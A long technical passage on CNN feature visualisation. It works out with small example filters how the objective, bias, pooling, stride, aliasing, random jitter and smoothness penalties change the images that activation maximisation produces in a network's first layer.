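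The image decides which positions are active, and the active positions decide how the image changes. Stripes are a pattern in which the two agree. Take square stripes of four dark and four light pixels. Filter A is active at four positions around each dark-to-light step, with sums of 2, 4, 4 and 2. Four copies of A at these positions add up to

(−1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 2, 2, 1),

which is negative on the four dark pixels and positive on the four light ones. The gradient pushes every pixel towards the value it already has, so the search has nothing left to change.

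On 64 pixels with values between −1 and 1, one dark-to-light edge gives a total of 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 12. Stripes with a period of eight pixels contain eight such edges and total 96. Narrower stripes contain more edges, but below a period of eight the responses to neighbouring edges interfere. Wider stripes contain fewer edges and more uniform areas, where A gives zero.

| Period of equal stripes | Positive responses in one period | Average over all positions |
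|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 4, 4 | 1.33 |
| 8 pixels | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 pixels | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 1.2 |

Stripes of equal width give the highest average when their period is eight pixels. On a wrapped row, no image can average more than 1.76, which is half the peak of A's amplitude spectrum, so these stripes reach 85 per cent of that limit.

Under an energy limit, the best repeating pattern is slightly finer. Three neighbouring copies of A, repeated every six pixels, add up to

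(0, −2, −2, 0, 2, 2),

a smooth grating with a period of six. With an average energy of one per pixel, it averages 1.63, compared with 1.60 for the best pattern of period seven and 1.58 for period eight. An energy limit would also allow the search to spend all the contrast on a single edge and make it very strong. On 60 pixels, however, the best such edge totals about 35, while the stripes total 98. Doubling the contrast of an edge doubles its response but takes four times the energy, so it is more efficient to build several moderate edges.

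Starting from weak noise, the search finds stripes in much the same way as with squares. Positions with larger weighted sums are more likely to be active, so on average the first steps strengthen each grating in proportion to |W(f)|². For filter A, this factor is about 12.4 at a period of 6.7 pixels, 4 at 4 pixels and 3.2 at 20 pixels. Stripes of roughly the right width therefore emerge all over the image at once, and the local noise determines their phase in each patch.

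A different starting image can prevent this. If the image begins with one full-contrast edge between two uniform areas, filter A outputs zero in those areas, and programs usually treat the ReLU's slope at zero as zero. The search therefore stays at a total of 12, even though 96 is possible. Unlike the single-position search, which reaches the same pattern from every start, a channel search can stop far from the best solution.

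Instead of searching for an image, one can measure a channel's average response to ready-made gratings. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) does this for trained networks, following experiments on the visual cortex. It varies the frequency or orientation of gratings of fixed contrast and records the spatial mean of each channel. For a first-layer filter without a bias, this mean after the ReLU is |W(f)|/π for a grating with values between −1 and 1, so the measurement traces out the filter's amplitude spectrum. Before the ReLU, the mean would be zero for every grating.

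### The bias and the width of the stripes

The bias can change the best image for a channel, because it determines how many positions are active, but it does not change the best image for a single unit. With the same weights as before and a bias of −3, filter A gives an output only where the weighted sum exceeds 3. The average output is then 0.25 for stripes of period eight and 0.33 for stripes of period six, so the narrower stripes activate the channel more.

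A negative bias also restricts which gratings produce any output. With values between −1 and 1 and a bias of −3, a smooth grating excites filter A only if its period is between about 4.9 and 10.4 pixels.

The bias matters even more for filters that respond to uniform light. Without a bias, the light-bar filter has a response of 1.1 at every position in a uniform light field. Equal stripes with a period of six produce a response of 2.5 in the middle of each light stripe but none on the dark stripes, so the average is 0.84. The search therefore produces a flat field even though the filter's weights show a bar. With a bias of −1, the stripes have the higher average, at 0.34 compared with 0.1 for the uniform field.

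Maximising the squared activations produces stripes for this filter even without a bias. The filter's amplitude spectrum is 1.1 at zero frequency and rises to 1.89 at a period of six pixels. If the objective is the mean activation instead, stripes are at a disadvantage because the ReLU removes the negative half of every cycle of a grating. A grating then averages about 0.45|W(f)|, while a uniform field with the same energy and the right sign averages |W(0)|. A pure grating therefore gives a higher mean only if the filter responds to it more than about 2.2 times as strongly as to the uniform field.

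| What the search adds up | Edge filter A | Light-bar filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums before the ReLU | No change in the interior | Uniform light field |
| Squared weighted sums | Grating, period 6.7 | Grating, period 6 |
| ReLU outputs, no bias, pixel limit | Stripes, period 8 | Uniform light field |
| ReLU outputs, negative bias, pixel limit | Stripes, period 6 (bias −3) | Stripes (bias −1) |

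### Orientation and colour

In two dimensions, a grating has one frequency across the image and another down it, which together set the spacing and direction of the stripes. A 5×5 filter made of five identical rows of A has its spectral peak at a period of 6.7 pixels across and no variation down, so the image that maximises the sum of squares has vertical stripes. Rotating the filter rotates the peak, and therefore the stripes. A channel image can thus show the orientation of a Gabor-like filter correctly without showing how many bands the filter has.

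Some filters respond equally to gratings in two directions. Under the squared objective, stripes in either direction score the same as a plaid made of both. Averaging after the ReLU favours a single grating. For a filter with no bias and no response to uniform fields, the average is about 11 per cent higher for a single grating than for a plaid of the same energy that combines both gratings equally. This is because the plaid concentrates its contrast where light bands cross, while the grating produces more even responses. Stripes can therefore appear even when the filter has no single preferred direction.

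For colour filters, each colour has its own amplitude spectrum. The best grating for the sum of squares lies at the frequency where

|W_red(f)|² + |W_green(f)|² + |W_blue(f)|²

is largest, and each colour varies in proportion to its own term |W(f)|. Suppose the weights are A for red, −A for green and zero for blue. Wherever red rises above its average, green falls below, and the result is alternating reddish and greenish stripes, again 6.7 pixels apart.

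Other colour filters respond most to zero frequency. Suppose all the red weights are positive and all the blue ones negative. Under a pixel limit, a uniform field with red at its maximum and blue at its minimum then gives every unit its highest possible response, so stripes cannot produce a higher one. Neighbouring units do not require conflicting pixel values, and the single-position and channel objectives produce the same colour.

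Real channel images are less tidy than the calculated ones. Kobayashi and Shouno made theirs at the full 224×224 size by maximising a channel's average activation, with the same optimiser settings as for single units. They call the images good-looking but don't say which experimental conditions made them vary. Judging by the arithmetic, the conditions could include the starting image, the limit on pixel values and the point at which the program reads the channel.

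One possible explanation is their blank starting image, which contains no noise for the search to amplify. In a first-layer channel with a stride of 1 and no pooling, all interior units would begin with the same response. If that response were positive, the search would initially behave as if it were maximising the plain average, and any stripes would have to spread inwards from the borders. The earliest layer they visualised also involves pooling and a stride of 2, which add their own patterns.

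### Averaging over part of a channel

*CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a tutorial that grew out of a 2021 course on AI safety, averages one channel over all positions. According to a comment in its code, one could average over only part of the image, but "there's not really a point". The example visualises a channel from the fourth block of VGG19, a 19-layer version of VGG, to see what kind of pattern excites it. The advice is sound if the part is large, because averaging over half the positions would fill roughly half the image with the same pattern.

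In the first layer, a small part gives a different picture. For filter A with pixels between −1 and 1, suppose the search adds up the ReLU outputs at L neighbouring positions and ignores the rest. With L = 1, the best image is a single edge and the total is 4. With L = 4 or 5, it is still a single edge, now with a total of 12. At L = 7, two edges do better. The pattern

(−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, any, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1)

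gives a total of 14, while one edge still gives 12. As L grows, more edges fit in and the picture becomes a field of stripes. An experimenter who sees stripes can therefore test where they come from by reducing the number of positions. If they shrink to one edge, the repetition came from adding up positions.

Programs sometimes leave out positions for a more practical reason. *Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020) averages over one channel in a middle layer of a ResNet but omits the two outermost positions on every side to avoid border artefacts. The code then crops 25 pixels from each side of the finished image.

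The crop is useful because leaving out positions doesn't remove every border effect. With the plain average and filter A, leaving out the two outermost positions at each end changes the gradient at the left border from (−2, −1) to (−1, −2, −2, −1). The affected strip grows from two pixels to four because the remaining units still cover the outer pixels with only some of their weights.

Fu makes a broader case for using one position. Few natural images contain the same feature everywhere, so Fu considers an image that repeats it at every location more useful as art than as a scientific tool. Fu ran the single-position search on AlexNet, starting from a blank image and from the natural patch that most excited the unit. In the first layer, the patterns the two searches added were perfectly correlated, as expected from the constant gradient. The correlation dropped sharply in later layers.

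Other single-component images are consistent with this. The first-layer images for VGG-M in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) show coloured edges and blobs.

Neither objective is always better. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* begins with a layer some way into GoogLeNet, where each unit still has a small receptive field, and describes the channel images there as "a tiling of them". Several layers later, where the images show wheels and dogs on leads, it suggests looking at single positions as well. A tiling is a reasonable way to display a texture, but copies of a filter only a few pixels wide overlap so heavily that their sum can have a different number of bands from any single copy.

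## How do pooling, the maximum and stride change the picture?

A researcher can maximise the average response in a channel or use another rule, such as maximising the largest response. The rule reduces the whole channel to the single number that the search increases, and it can be changed without changing the network. Many networks also have a pooling layer, which combines neighbouring responses. People often confuse the two steps because both can use a maximum or an average, but the pooling layer is part of the network, as is the stride.

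The numbers for filter A = (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) and the light-bar filter again come from applying the definitions to rows whose ends join. A pixel limit keeps each pixel's value between −1 and 1.

### Taking the maximum over positions

If the search increases only the largest weighted sum in the channel, the gradient is one copy of the filter at the position with that sum. For filter A with a stride of 1, a step of size ε raises the sum at that position by 4ε, raises the sums one position to either side by 2ε, and lowers the sums two to four positions away. The same position therefore keeps the largest sum, and the search builds the same patch as it would with the single-position objective. The starting noise determines where the patch appears, and the rest of the image stays as noise.

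With a blank starting image, all interior positions tie for the maximum, and the result depends on how the software handles ties. If it picks one of the tied positions, one copy of the filter appears there. Some software instead shares the gradient equally among them, so the optimisation begins exactly as it would with a plain average.

Researchers often use the maximum when they choose photographs instead of optimising an image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed the image patches that produced a channel's nine strongest activations over a validation set. Each patch comes from one position, so it doesn't have the repetition that averaging over a channel causes.

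### Powers between the average and the maximum

The average and the maximum are the two ends of a family of rules. For non-negative responses r at M positions, the power mean is

((1/M) Σ_m r(m)^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, with p = 2 it is the root mean square, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Pooling layers use the same family over small windows. For example, *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013) analyses the cases p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞.

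Under an energy limit, the power decides whether contrast should be spread out or concentrated. Imagine dividing a fixed energy equally among K copies of the filter, placed too far apart to affect one another. Each copy then has 1/√K of the full contrast, so the sum of the p-th powers is proportional to

K · (1/√K)^p = K^(1 − p/2).

For p = 1 this grows with K, so many weak copies do better than one strong one. For p = 4 it shrinks as K grows, so a single copy does best. For p = 2 the number of copies makes no difference, and the outcome depends on how much neighbouring copies reinforce each other where they overlap.

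Filter A shows both outcomes. One copy of it with an energy of 1 gives a weighted sum of 2 at its own position, and 1, −0.5, −1 and −0.5 at the next four positions on each side. The squares of these sums add up to 9, while the best grating with the same energy gives about 12.4, so stripes score higher with squares. With fourth powers, the single copy gives 20.25 and the best grating on a ring of 64 pixels gives 3.6. A search that starts from the single copy adds a faint band on each side, about a sixth as strong as the edge, and settles at a score of about 21.2. Raising the weighted sums to an even power removes their sign, so the photographic negative of this image scores just as well.

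Under a pixel limit, raising the contrast in one place no longer takes energy from another, so stripes fill the image at any finite power. The power can still change their spacing. If the search averages the ReLU outputs, equal stripes with a period of eight pixels score 1.5, ahead of 1.33 for a period of six. If it averages the squares of the outputs, the period of six scores higher, at 5.33 against 5. High powers give most weight to units that reach their ceiling of 4. At most a third of A's units can do so at once, and stripes with a period of six reach that maximum.

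### Average and maximum pooling

Suppose the network pools the ReLU outputs in side-by-side windows four positions wide, and the researcher then averages the pooled values.

Average pooling changes nothing in this case because every position counts equally. The average of the window averages is the average over all positions, so period-eight stripes still score 1.5. If the windows were instead three positions wide and moved by two, every second position would fall into two windows and the others into one. The search would then give some positions more weight for reasons unrelated to the filter.

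Max pooling changes the problem more. Over one period, the eight-pixel stripes give ReLU outputs of

2, 4, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0.

If the border between two windows falls between the 4s, each window contains a 4 and every pooled unit reaches the ceiling of 4. If one window contains the whole group 2, 4, 4, 2, the next contains only zeros, and the average falls to 2. Sliding the stripes sideways can therefore double the objective, whereas it made no difference at stride 1 without pooling.

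Many other images also reach the ceiling, including suitably placed stripes with a period of six. So does this uneven row, repeated every 16 pixels:

(−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, any, 1, 1, −1, −1, any, 1, 1).

All the pooled units output 4 when the windows are suitably placed. Images with different spacings score equally in the search, so the final spacing depends on the starting noise and the position of the windows, and no longer describes the filter.

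Max pooling also makes the gradient less orderly. It passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest response in each window, which adds one copy of the filter there. Copies of A that lie two to four positions apart weaken each other, and the maxima in neighbouring windows will often be that close. In some windows the maximum may then move to another position during the search, while other windows end up with a response below 4.

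The earliest ResNet34 units that Kobayashi and Shouno visualised were max-pooled. An image that maximises one of these units needs only one copy of the filter somewhere in the receptive field. In their blank starting image, every position in the window gives the same response, so the copy's location provides no information about the filter. In natural patches, the position with the strongest response varies, so averaging the patches mixes several positions. This may partly explain their observation that the averages show broad tendencies but make detailed properties hard to find.

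### Root-of-squares pooling

A third kind of pooling squares the responses, averages the squares over the window and takes the square root. If the layer squares A's weighted sums without a ReLU, the period-eight stripes give

4, 16, 16, 4, 4, 16, 16, 4.

Any four neighbours add up to 40, so every pooled unit outputs √10, or about 3.16, wherever the windows fall. Stripe spacing still affects the output, which averages 3.25 for equal stripes with a period of six and 2.81 for those with a period of ten. Unlike max pooling, this rule therefore keeps some information about the filter's preferred frequency. Like any rule based on squared sums, it loses the direction of the edge.

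Even the image for one pooled unit can contain an extra edge. Under a pixel limit, a best patch for a root-of-squares unit is

(−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1),

a light bar with two edges, which gives about 3.46. One average-pooled unit of the same width, reading the ReLU outputs, does best with a single edge and an output of 3. A max-pooled unit needs only one copy of A to reach 4.

Putting a ReLU before the squares removes the negative responses. The period-eight stripes then average between 1.58 and 2.24, depending on where the windows fall, and a window of four is now too narrow to even out the result.

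Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*, tested what this kind of pooling does in a trained network. They took two versions of a photograph, one shifted by eight pixels, and synthesised the sequence of images between them that followed the shortest path in the network's responses. If the network handled the shift smoothly, the sequence should show the picture sliding across. They used the responses after the third pooling stage of the 16-layer VGG network. With the network's original max pooling, the middle images looked like a double exposure, with visible artefacts. The sequences for a 4° rotation and a 10 per cent enlargement also failed to show a smooth change.

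They blamed the pooling layers, because VGG's convolutions all have a stride of 1. Replacing max pooling with root-of-squares pooling removed most of the artefacts. But the replacement also widened the window from 2×2 to a smoothly weighted 6×6, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the squares from that of the wider window.

### How stride folds the filter

Stride does not change the best image for a single first-layer unit, because the unit's gradient is still the filter. But it affects which units the channel contains, and so how the copies of the filter overlap when a search combines them.

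At stride 1, the plain average gives every interior pixel the same gradient. With a stride of s, only every s-th weight reaches a given pixel. Numbering the weights from zero, the gradient at pixel n is

∂J/∂x(n) = (1/M) Σ w(u), summed over the u that leave the same remainder as n when divided by s.

The filter is in effect cut into pieces of length s, which are added together. This sum repeats every s pixels across the interior of the image.

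For filter A, strides of 2 and 3 still give zero everywhere, because the weights in each sum happen to cancel. A stride of 4 adds the first weight to the last and leaves (0, −1, 0, 1), so the search produces lines that repeat every four pixels. With a stride of 5, the receptive fields no longer overlap, so no weights are added together. The search then tiles the row with copies of A, and every unit can reach 4 under a pixel limit. At stride 1, the same row, with the middle pixel of each copy at zero, gives an average activation of only 1.2 after the ReLU.

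With the light-bar filter, stride can also turn a flat field into stripes. At stride 2 the gradient alternates between about 0.53 and 0.59, which still gives a uniform field under a pixel limit. At stride 4 it cycles through about 0.27, −0.41, 0.27 and 1, so a pixel limit produces a dark line at every fourth pixel.

In two dimensions, the filter folds along both its height and its width. AlexNet's 11×11 filters and stride of 4 give a 4×4 tile, so 121 weights per colour reduce to 16 sums. The 7×7 filters and stride of 2 in GoogLeNet and ResNet give a 2×2 tile, or four sums per colour. VGG's first layer has a stride of 1, which gives one sum per colour. If the pattern in an image from one of these networks repeats at exactly the stride, its spacing may therefore come from the architecture.

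### Aliasing and stripes that lock to the stride

Keeping only every s-th response also makes some gratings indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. With a stride of 4, for example, every unit in a channel covers the same part of a grating with a period of four pixels. The responses are therefore equal everywhere and don't show that the image has stripes. More generally, two gratings whose frequencies differ by a multiple of 1/s produce the same pattern of responses over the channel, though its strength and phase may differ.

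Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, give a formula for this mixing. They were studying numerical stability, but their calculation also applies to feature visualisation. The operator at its centre applies the strided filters to a signal and then sends the results back through the same filters. Up to a factor of two, this is the gradient of the sum of squared responses. For one filter and a stride of s, the contribution that frequency f receives from frequency f − n/s is weighted by

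(1/s) · W(f) · W*(f − n/s), for n = 0, 1, …, s − 1.

W(f) is the complex sum whose magnitude gives the amplitude spectrum, and the star means the complex conjugate. At stride 1, only the n = 0 term remains, so each grating grows independently. A larger stride adds terms that make each grating's growth depend on others, and the search can no longer converge to a single frequency.

For a given energy, the highest possible sum of squares is then the largest value of

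(1/s) Σ_n |W(f − n/s)|².

With filter A and a stride of 2, the best image is mainly a grating with a period of about 6.9 pixels, plus a finer one with a period of 2.8 pixels and a tenth of the contrast. With a stride of 4, the best image repeats exactly every eight pixels, which is twice the stride. Copies of A and its negative alternate every four pixels and add up to a triangular wave. The stride also fixes the position of the stripes, which could be anywhere at a stride of 1, though light and dark can still swap.

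| Stride | Plain average, one repeat of the change to the image | Sum of squares, best image under an energy limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Grating, period 6.7 |
| 2 | None | Grating, period 6.9, with a faint one of period 2.8 |
| 3 | None | (−2, −2, 0, 2, 2, 0), period 6 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0, 1) | (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1), period 8 |
| 5 | (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) | Separate copies of A, with any strengths and signs |

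The average of the ReLU outputs also depends on position. With a stride of 4 and stripes with a period of eight, the average is 2 when an output of 4 falls on a sampled position, and 1 when an output of 2 does.

Max pooling can correct some of this, because a pooling window often contains a unit near the peak of the response even if its neighbours miss it. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) use this in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* to show that max pooling after Gabor-like filters can reduce the effects of aliasing. Their error bound depends on a conjecture that they do not prove, and they find exceptions at frequencies where the responses in a window have similar phases. AlexNet, for example, has a stride of 4 and 3×3 pooling windows. If an image has vertical stripes with a period of four pixels, all nine units in a window receive the same input, so taking the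 maximum has no effect. A search for such stripes still has to line them up with the sampling grid.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

In images made from deeper layers, these effects appear as fine checkerboards. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) trace them to how a network computes gradients. When the gradient passes backwards through a strided convolution, each unit adds a weighted copy of its filter to the gradient of the layer below. If the filter size is not divisible by the stride, some pixels receive more copies than others.

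A filter of width 3 with a stride of 2 covers some pixels twice and others once. In two dimensions, it covers the most covered pixels four times and the least covered once. For the 7×7 filters of GoogLeNet and ResNet, the most covered pixels receive 16 copies of the filter and the least covered receive nine. For AlexNet, the counts are nine and four.

The pattern depends on the filter's weights as well as on how many copies of the filter cover each pixel. Filter A is five pixels wide, so with a stride of 5 it covers all pixels equally, but its gradient is still uneven. In this example the unevenness is the filter itself, so removing it would remove the correct answer. Odena and colleagues also found artefacts in networks with even coverage, although these seemed milder.

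One of their experiments varied the first-layer stride of the discriminator in generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. The generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator's first layer. The generated images had strong artefacts that repeated every two pixels when that layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild ones when the stride was 1. This is good evidence that first-layer stride can cause visible artefacts in an optimised image, though the experiment adjusted a generator's weights rather than the pixels of one picture.

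Odena and colleagues attributed a less regular kind of noise in DeepDream images to max pooling. Later measurements by Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, support a connection. They found a clear checkerboard in the gradients of a ResNet50 after max pooling and a weaker one after average pooling. High-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training was not needed to produce it. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, the two networks' curves clearly diverged. These were gradients of a class prediction, but a search for an image that activates a deep channel sends its gradient back through the same kinds of layer.

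*Feature Visualization* is more cautious about what causes the noise in optimised images. Olah and colleagues describe strided convolutions and pooling as an important part of the explanation, but acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the patterns form. There is less uncertainty in the first layer, because one can calculate the folded weights and compare them with the image.

### Changing the first layer

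Zeiler and Fergus used visualisations to redesign AlexNet. They projected activations back to pixels through a reversed copy of the network. The second-layer pictures showed aliasing artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. The first-layer filters were also mostly of very high or very low frequency, with few in between.

They reduced the stride to 2 and the filter size from 11×11 to 7×7. The new second-layer pictures no longer showed the artefacts, the first-layer filters were more distinctive, and classification improved. The calculations above make the stride a plausible cause of the artefacts. But they changed the filter size at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects from the pictures alone.

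Another remedy is to keep the total reduction in resolution but blur the responses before discarding any. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) points out that max pooling first takes the maximum around every position and then keeps only some of the results. With windows of two moved by two, the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The same signal shifted by one place becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). Blurring between the two steps gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) instead, which are much closer together. For strided convolutions, Zhang computes the responses at a stride of 1, applies the ReLU, blurs the result, and then discards some of the values.

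Zhang describes three blurs, with weights proportional to (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). If the network keeps every second position of the blurred output, each of these blurs gives all the original positions equal total weight. With (1, 2, 1), for example, a kept position counts 2, and a discarded position counts 1 through each of its two neighbours. The channel average is therefore the same as at stride 1, apart from the borders, and the period-eight stripes return in filter A's channel image. An average over windows of three would weight the positions unevenly, so it would not have this effect.

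In practice, the first layer often doesn't get this treatment. Running it at full resolution takes a lot of computation, so Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet unchanged. A ResNet described as anti-aliased can therefore still have the folding of its original first layer. In AlexNet, the blur replaced only part of the stride. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes the same compromise for a first layer with a stride of 4, where the convolution moves by two pixels and a blurred reduction by two follows. By the calculation above, the ReLU average of such a channel gives the picture for a stride of 2.

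Blurring raised ResNet50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points in Zhang's tests and made its classifications more consistent when images were shifted. But *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports much smaller gains in invariance on ImageNet than on CIFAR10, a set of small images. For images unlike the training data, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' top prediction up to 20 per cent of the time. Optimised fields of stripes are also unlike the training data, so stability on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a network will be stable on these stripes.

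Aliasing remains an active research problem. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still lists strided convolution and pooling as sources of inconsistent responses to shifted images. It also describes Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling, which compares the possible sampling grids and keeps the one with the most energy. With filter A, a stride of 4 and period-eight stripes, this method would always choose a grid that contains the 4s, so the average after the ReLU would be 2 wherever the stripes fell.

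*UNet-AF* (2026) replaces max pooling with blurred pooling. It also replaces the ReLU with a filtered, smoother function, because the ReLU's sharp corner creates high frequencies that a later reduction in resolution can alias. The calculations for the ReLU average would need redoing for such a network, even at stride 1.

The table compares the combining rules for filter A. The stride is 1 and the limit is on pixel values unless a row lists a different stride or limit.

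| Combining rule | Image obtained | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over positions | One copy of A's best patch | Signs and order of the weights | Relative sizes of the weights, which an energy limit would keep |
| Plain average | No change in the interior | Sum of the weights | Their order |
| Plain average, stride 4 | Lines with period 4 | Four sums of weights | The individual weights in each sum |
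| Plain average, stride 5 | A tiled side by side | Signs and order of the weights | Any preferred spacing, since the stride sets it |
| Sum of squares, energy limit | Grating, period 6.7 | Strongest frequency | Number of bands and which side of the edge is dark |
| Sum of fourth powers, energy limit | One edge with faint side bands | Most of the filter's shape | Which side of the edge is dark |
| Average of ReLU outputs, with or without side-by-side average pooling | Stripes, period 8 | Approximate scale | Number of bands and which side of the edge is dark |
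| Average after max pooling, width 4 | Even or uneven stripes | A rough range of scales | Preferred spacing and number of bands |
| Average after root-of-squares pooling, width 4, no ReLU | Stripes, period 6 | Approximate frequency | Number of bands and which side of the edge is dark |

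## How do image constraints and random shifts alter the result?

The searches described so far change the pixels directly and keep the image still. Most published searches instead describe the image by its frequencies, shift and rotate it slightly at every step, or penalise sharp changes. Researchers introduced these measures to suppress noise in images made from deep layers, but in the first layer they can widen an edge, multiply it into stripes or hide the filter's preferred frequency.

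The worked examples are again calculated for filter A = (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) and the light-bar filter, with a stride of 1 unless stated otherwise.

### A standard recipe

Olah and colleagues give their full settings in *Feature Visualization*. They stored the image as Fourier coefficients, which record the amplitude and phase of each grating in it, and adjusted those coefficients instead of the pixels. They scaled the frequencies so that all of them would have equal energy in typical photographs, and mixed the three colours so that they would no longer vary together. The Adam optimiser then ran for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program did the following to the image before passing it to the network:

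1. added 16 pixels of padding on each side, to avoid edge artefacts;
2. shifted the image at random by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescaled it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
4. rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
5. shifted it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. cropped the padding.

Random shifts favour patterns that still excite the network after a small movement. Fine noise that works only at one exact alignment is not reinforced consistently from step to step, so it fades relative to patterns that tolerate the shifts.

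### Random shifts turn one position into many

Shifting the image under a fixed unit is the same as moving the unit over a fixed image. If p(τ) is the probability of a shift τ and r(m) the response at position m, a search that maximises the unit at position m₀ is really maximising

Σ_τ p(τ) · r(m₀ + τ),

a weighted average over nearby positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the shifts, or jitter, as an average of this kind in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*. Their program doesn't compute the average but draws a new shift at each step, and over many steps the effect is much the same.

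If each shift in the standard recipe runs from zero to its maximum, the two shifts together cover 25 positions along a row, and the middle nine are the most likely. A 7-pixel filter is much narrower than this range, and A is narrower still.

If the search maximises the unit's output after the ReLU, stripes score higher than a single edge. With pixels between −1 and 1, one dark-to-light edge in the best place gives unit A an average output of 0.71 over the random shifts, while stripes with a period of eight pixels give about 1.5. The search therefore favours a patch of stripes about as wide as the range of shifts, even though it is optimising only one unit.

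If the search uses the weighted sum before the ReLU, the copies of A mostly cancel, as they do in a plain average over a channel. They leave a single soft edge almost six times as wide as the filter, with a dark band 12 pixels wide, five unchanged pixels and a light band 12 pixels wide. The same random shifts can therefore produce too many edges or one that is far too broad, depending on where the program reads the activation.

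Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided both problems in the first layer, perhaps without intending to. They set the number of possible shifts in each direction to about a quarter of the layer's stride. Their three networks have first-layer strides of 4, 2 and 1, so the rule allows no movement there. This is consistent with the coloured edges and blobs in their first-layer images.

Random shifts make little difference to the channel objective at stride 1, because it already averages over positions, but they help at larger strides. A channel with a stride of 4 samples only every fourth position, and the shifts move the image under this sampling grid. With the standard recipe, the four possible alignments occur almost equally often (39, 38, 38 and 38 times in 153). The average over many steps is therefore close to the average at stride 1, and the lines that aliasing at stride 4 would otherwise produce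 from filter A nearly vanish. Mahendran and Vedaldi also say that jitter counterbalances the downsampling in early layers.

### Rotation and rescaling

Rotation averages the response over orientations, and rescaling averages it over stripe widths. The ranges in the standard recipe are too small to have much effect on a small filter's response. For a 5×5 filter made of five identical rows of A, turning the grating that produces the strongest response by 5 degrees lowers the response by 0.7 per cent, and changing its stripe width by 5 per cent lowers it by 0.3 per cent.

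A larger filter for finer stripes is more sensitive to rotation. If an 11×11 filter responds to vertical stripes with a period of three pixels, and its weights don't vary from top to bottom, rotating the image by 5 degrees reduces its response by 16 per cent. The search then somewhat favours coarser stripes, because a small rotation reduces the response to them less.

Rotating and rescaling the image also shift patterns away from the centre. At a distance of 100 pixels from the centre, a 5-degree rotation shifts a pattern by almost nine pixels and a 5 per cent rescaling shifts it by five. A single-position search for a unit near the border therefore averages over more positions than the random shifts alone would produce.

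### Penalties on sharp changes

Another common measure, the total-variation penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts the total from the objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the standard version, which adds up the size of each change, left isolated spikes in images they had reconstructed from a network's responses. They settled on squared differences instead, which removed the spikes at the cost of some blur. For a row of pixels, the squared version charges a grating of frequency f in proportion to

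4 sin²(πf) · E(f),

where E(f) is the grating's energy. Coarse stripes cost little and fine stripes a lot.

If the search maximises the sum of squared responses at fixed energy, this penalty is subtracted directly from the squared amplitude spectrum. A's best grating has a period of 6.7 pixels without a penalty, 7.4 with a penalty of strength 4, and 11.8 with a strength of 20. At strengths of 36 and above, the penalty on every grating is at least as large as its summed squared response, so no image scores higher than a uniform field. The width of the stripes therefore depends partly on the penalty strength chosen for the program.

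The unsquared penalty, by contrast, leaves the best period for A's average ReLU output at eight pixels, among full-contrast stripes of equal width, until its strength reaches 3 and the response no longer exceeds the penalty. It measures the total rise and fall across the image, so widening the stripes reduces the penalty and the response together.

For a single unit, a smoothness penalty returns a blurred copy of the filter. With a moderate setting, in which the blur halves with each pixel of distance, A becomes

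(−0.25, −0.5, −1, −0.86, 0, 0.86, 1, 0.5, 0.25).

The image still has one edge, but it now extends beyond the five pixels in the unit's receptive field, because the penalty makes neighbouring pixels more alike. The same smoothing completely removes the dark flanks from the light-bar filter's image. An experimenter would see a soft light line and miss that the filter responds more strongly when both sides of the line are dark.

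Some programs blur the image after every step instead. Olah and colleagues point out that this amounts to penalizing each Fourier component, with a larger penalty for higher frequencies. They concede that such methods discourage legitimate fine features, including edges, along with the noise. Sharp edges require high frequencies, so a penalty based on frequency alone suppresses them too. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but tries to preserve its edges, works slightly better.

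If a program applies the small blur (1, 2, 1)/4 after each step of a single-position search, the dark and light sides of A's edge also keep spreading. After 2,560 steps, they extend tens of pixels into parts of the image that don't affect the unit.

Strong smoothing can usefully reduce repetition in visualisations of deep layers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, noticed that gradient steps both strengthen the object fragments already in an image and draw new ones, which produces many repeated pieces. Very strong smoothing produced one blurry object in the centre, so they began with a heavily smoothed image and then refined the centre more than the edges. For a first-layer channel, concentrating the updates on a small area would limit the number of stripes, but that number would depend on the size of the area.

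### Searching in Fourier space

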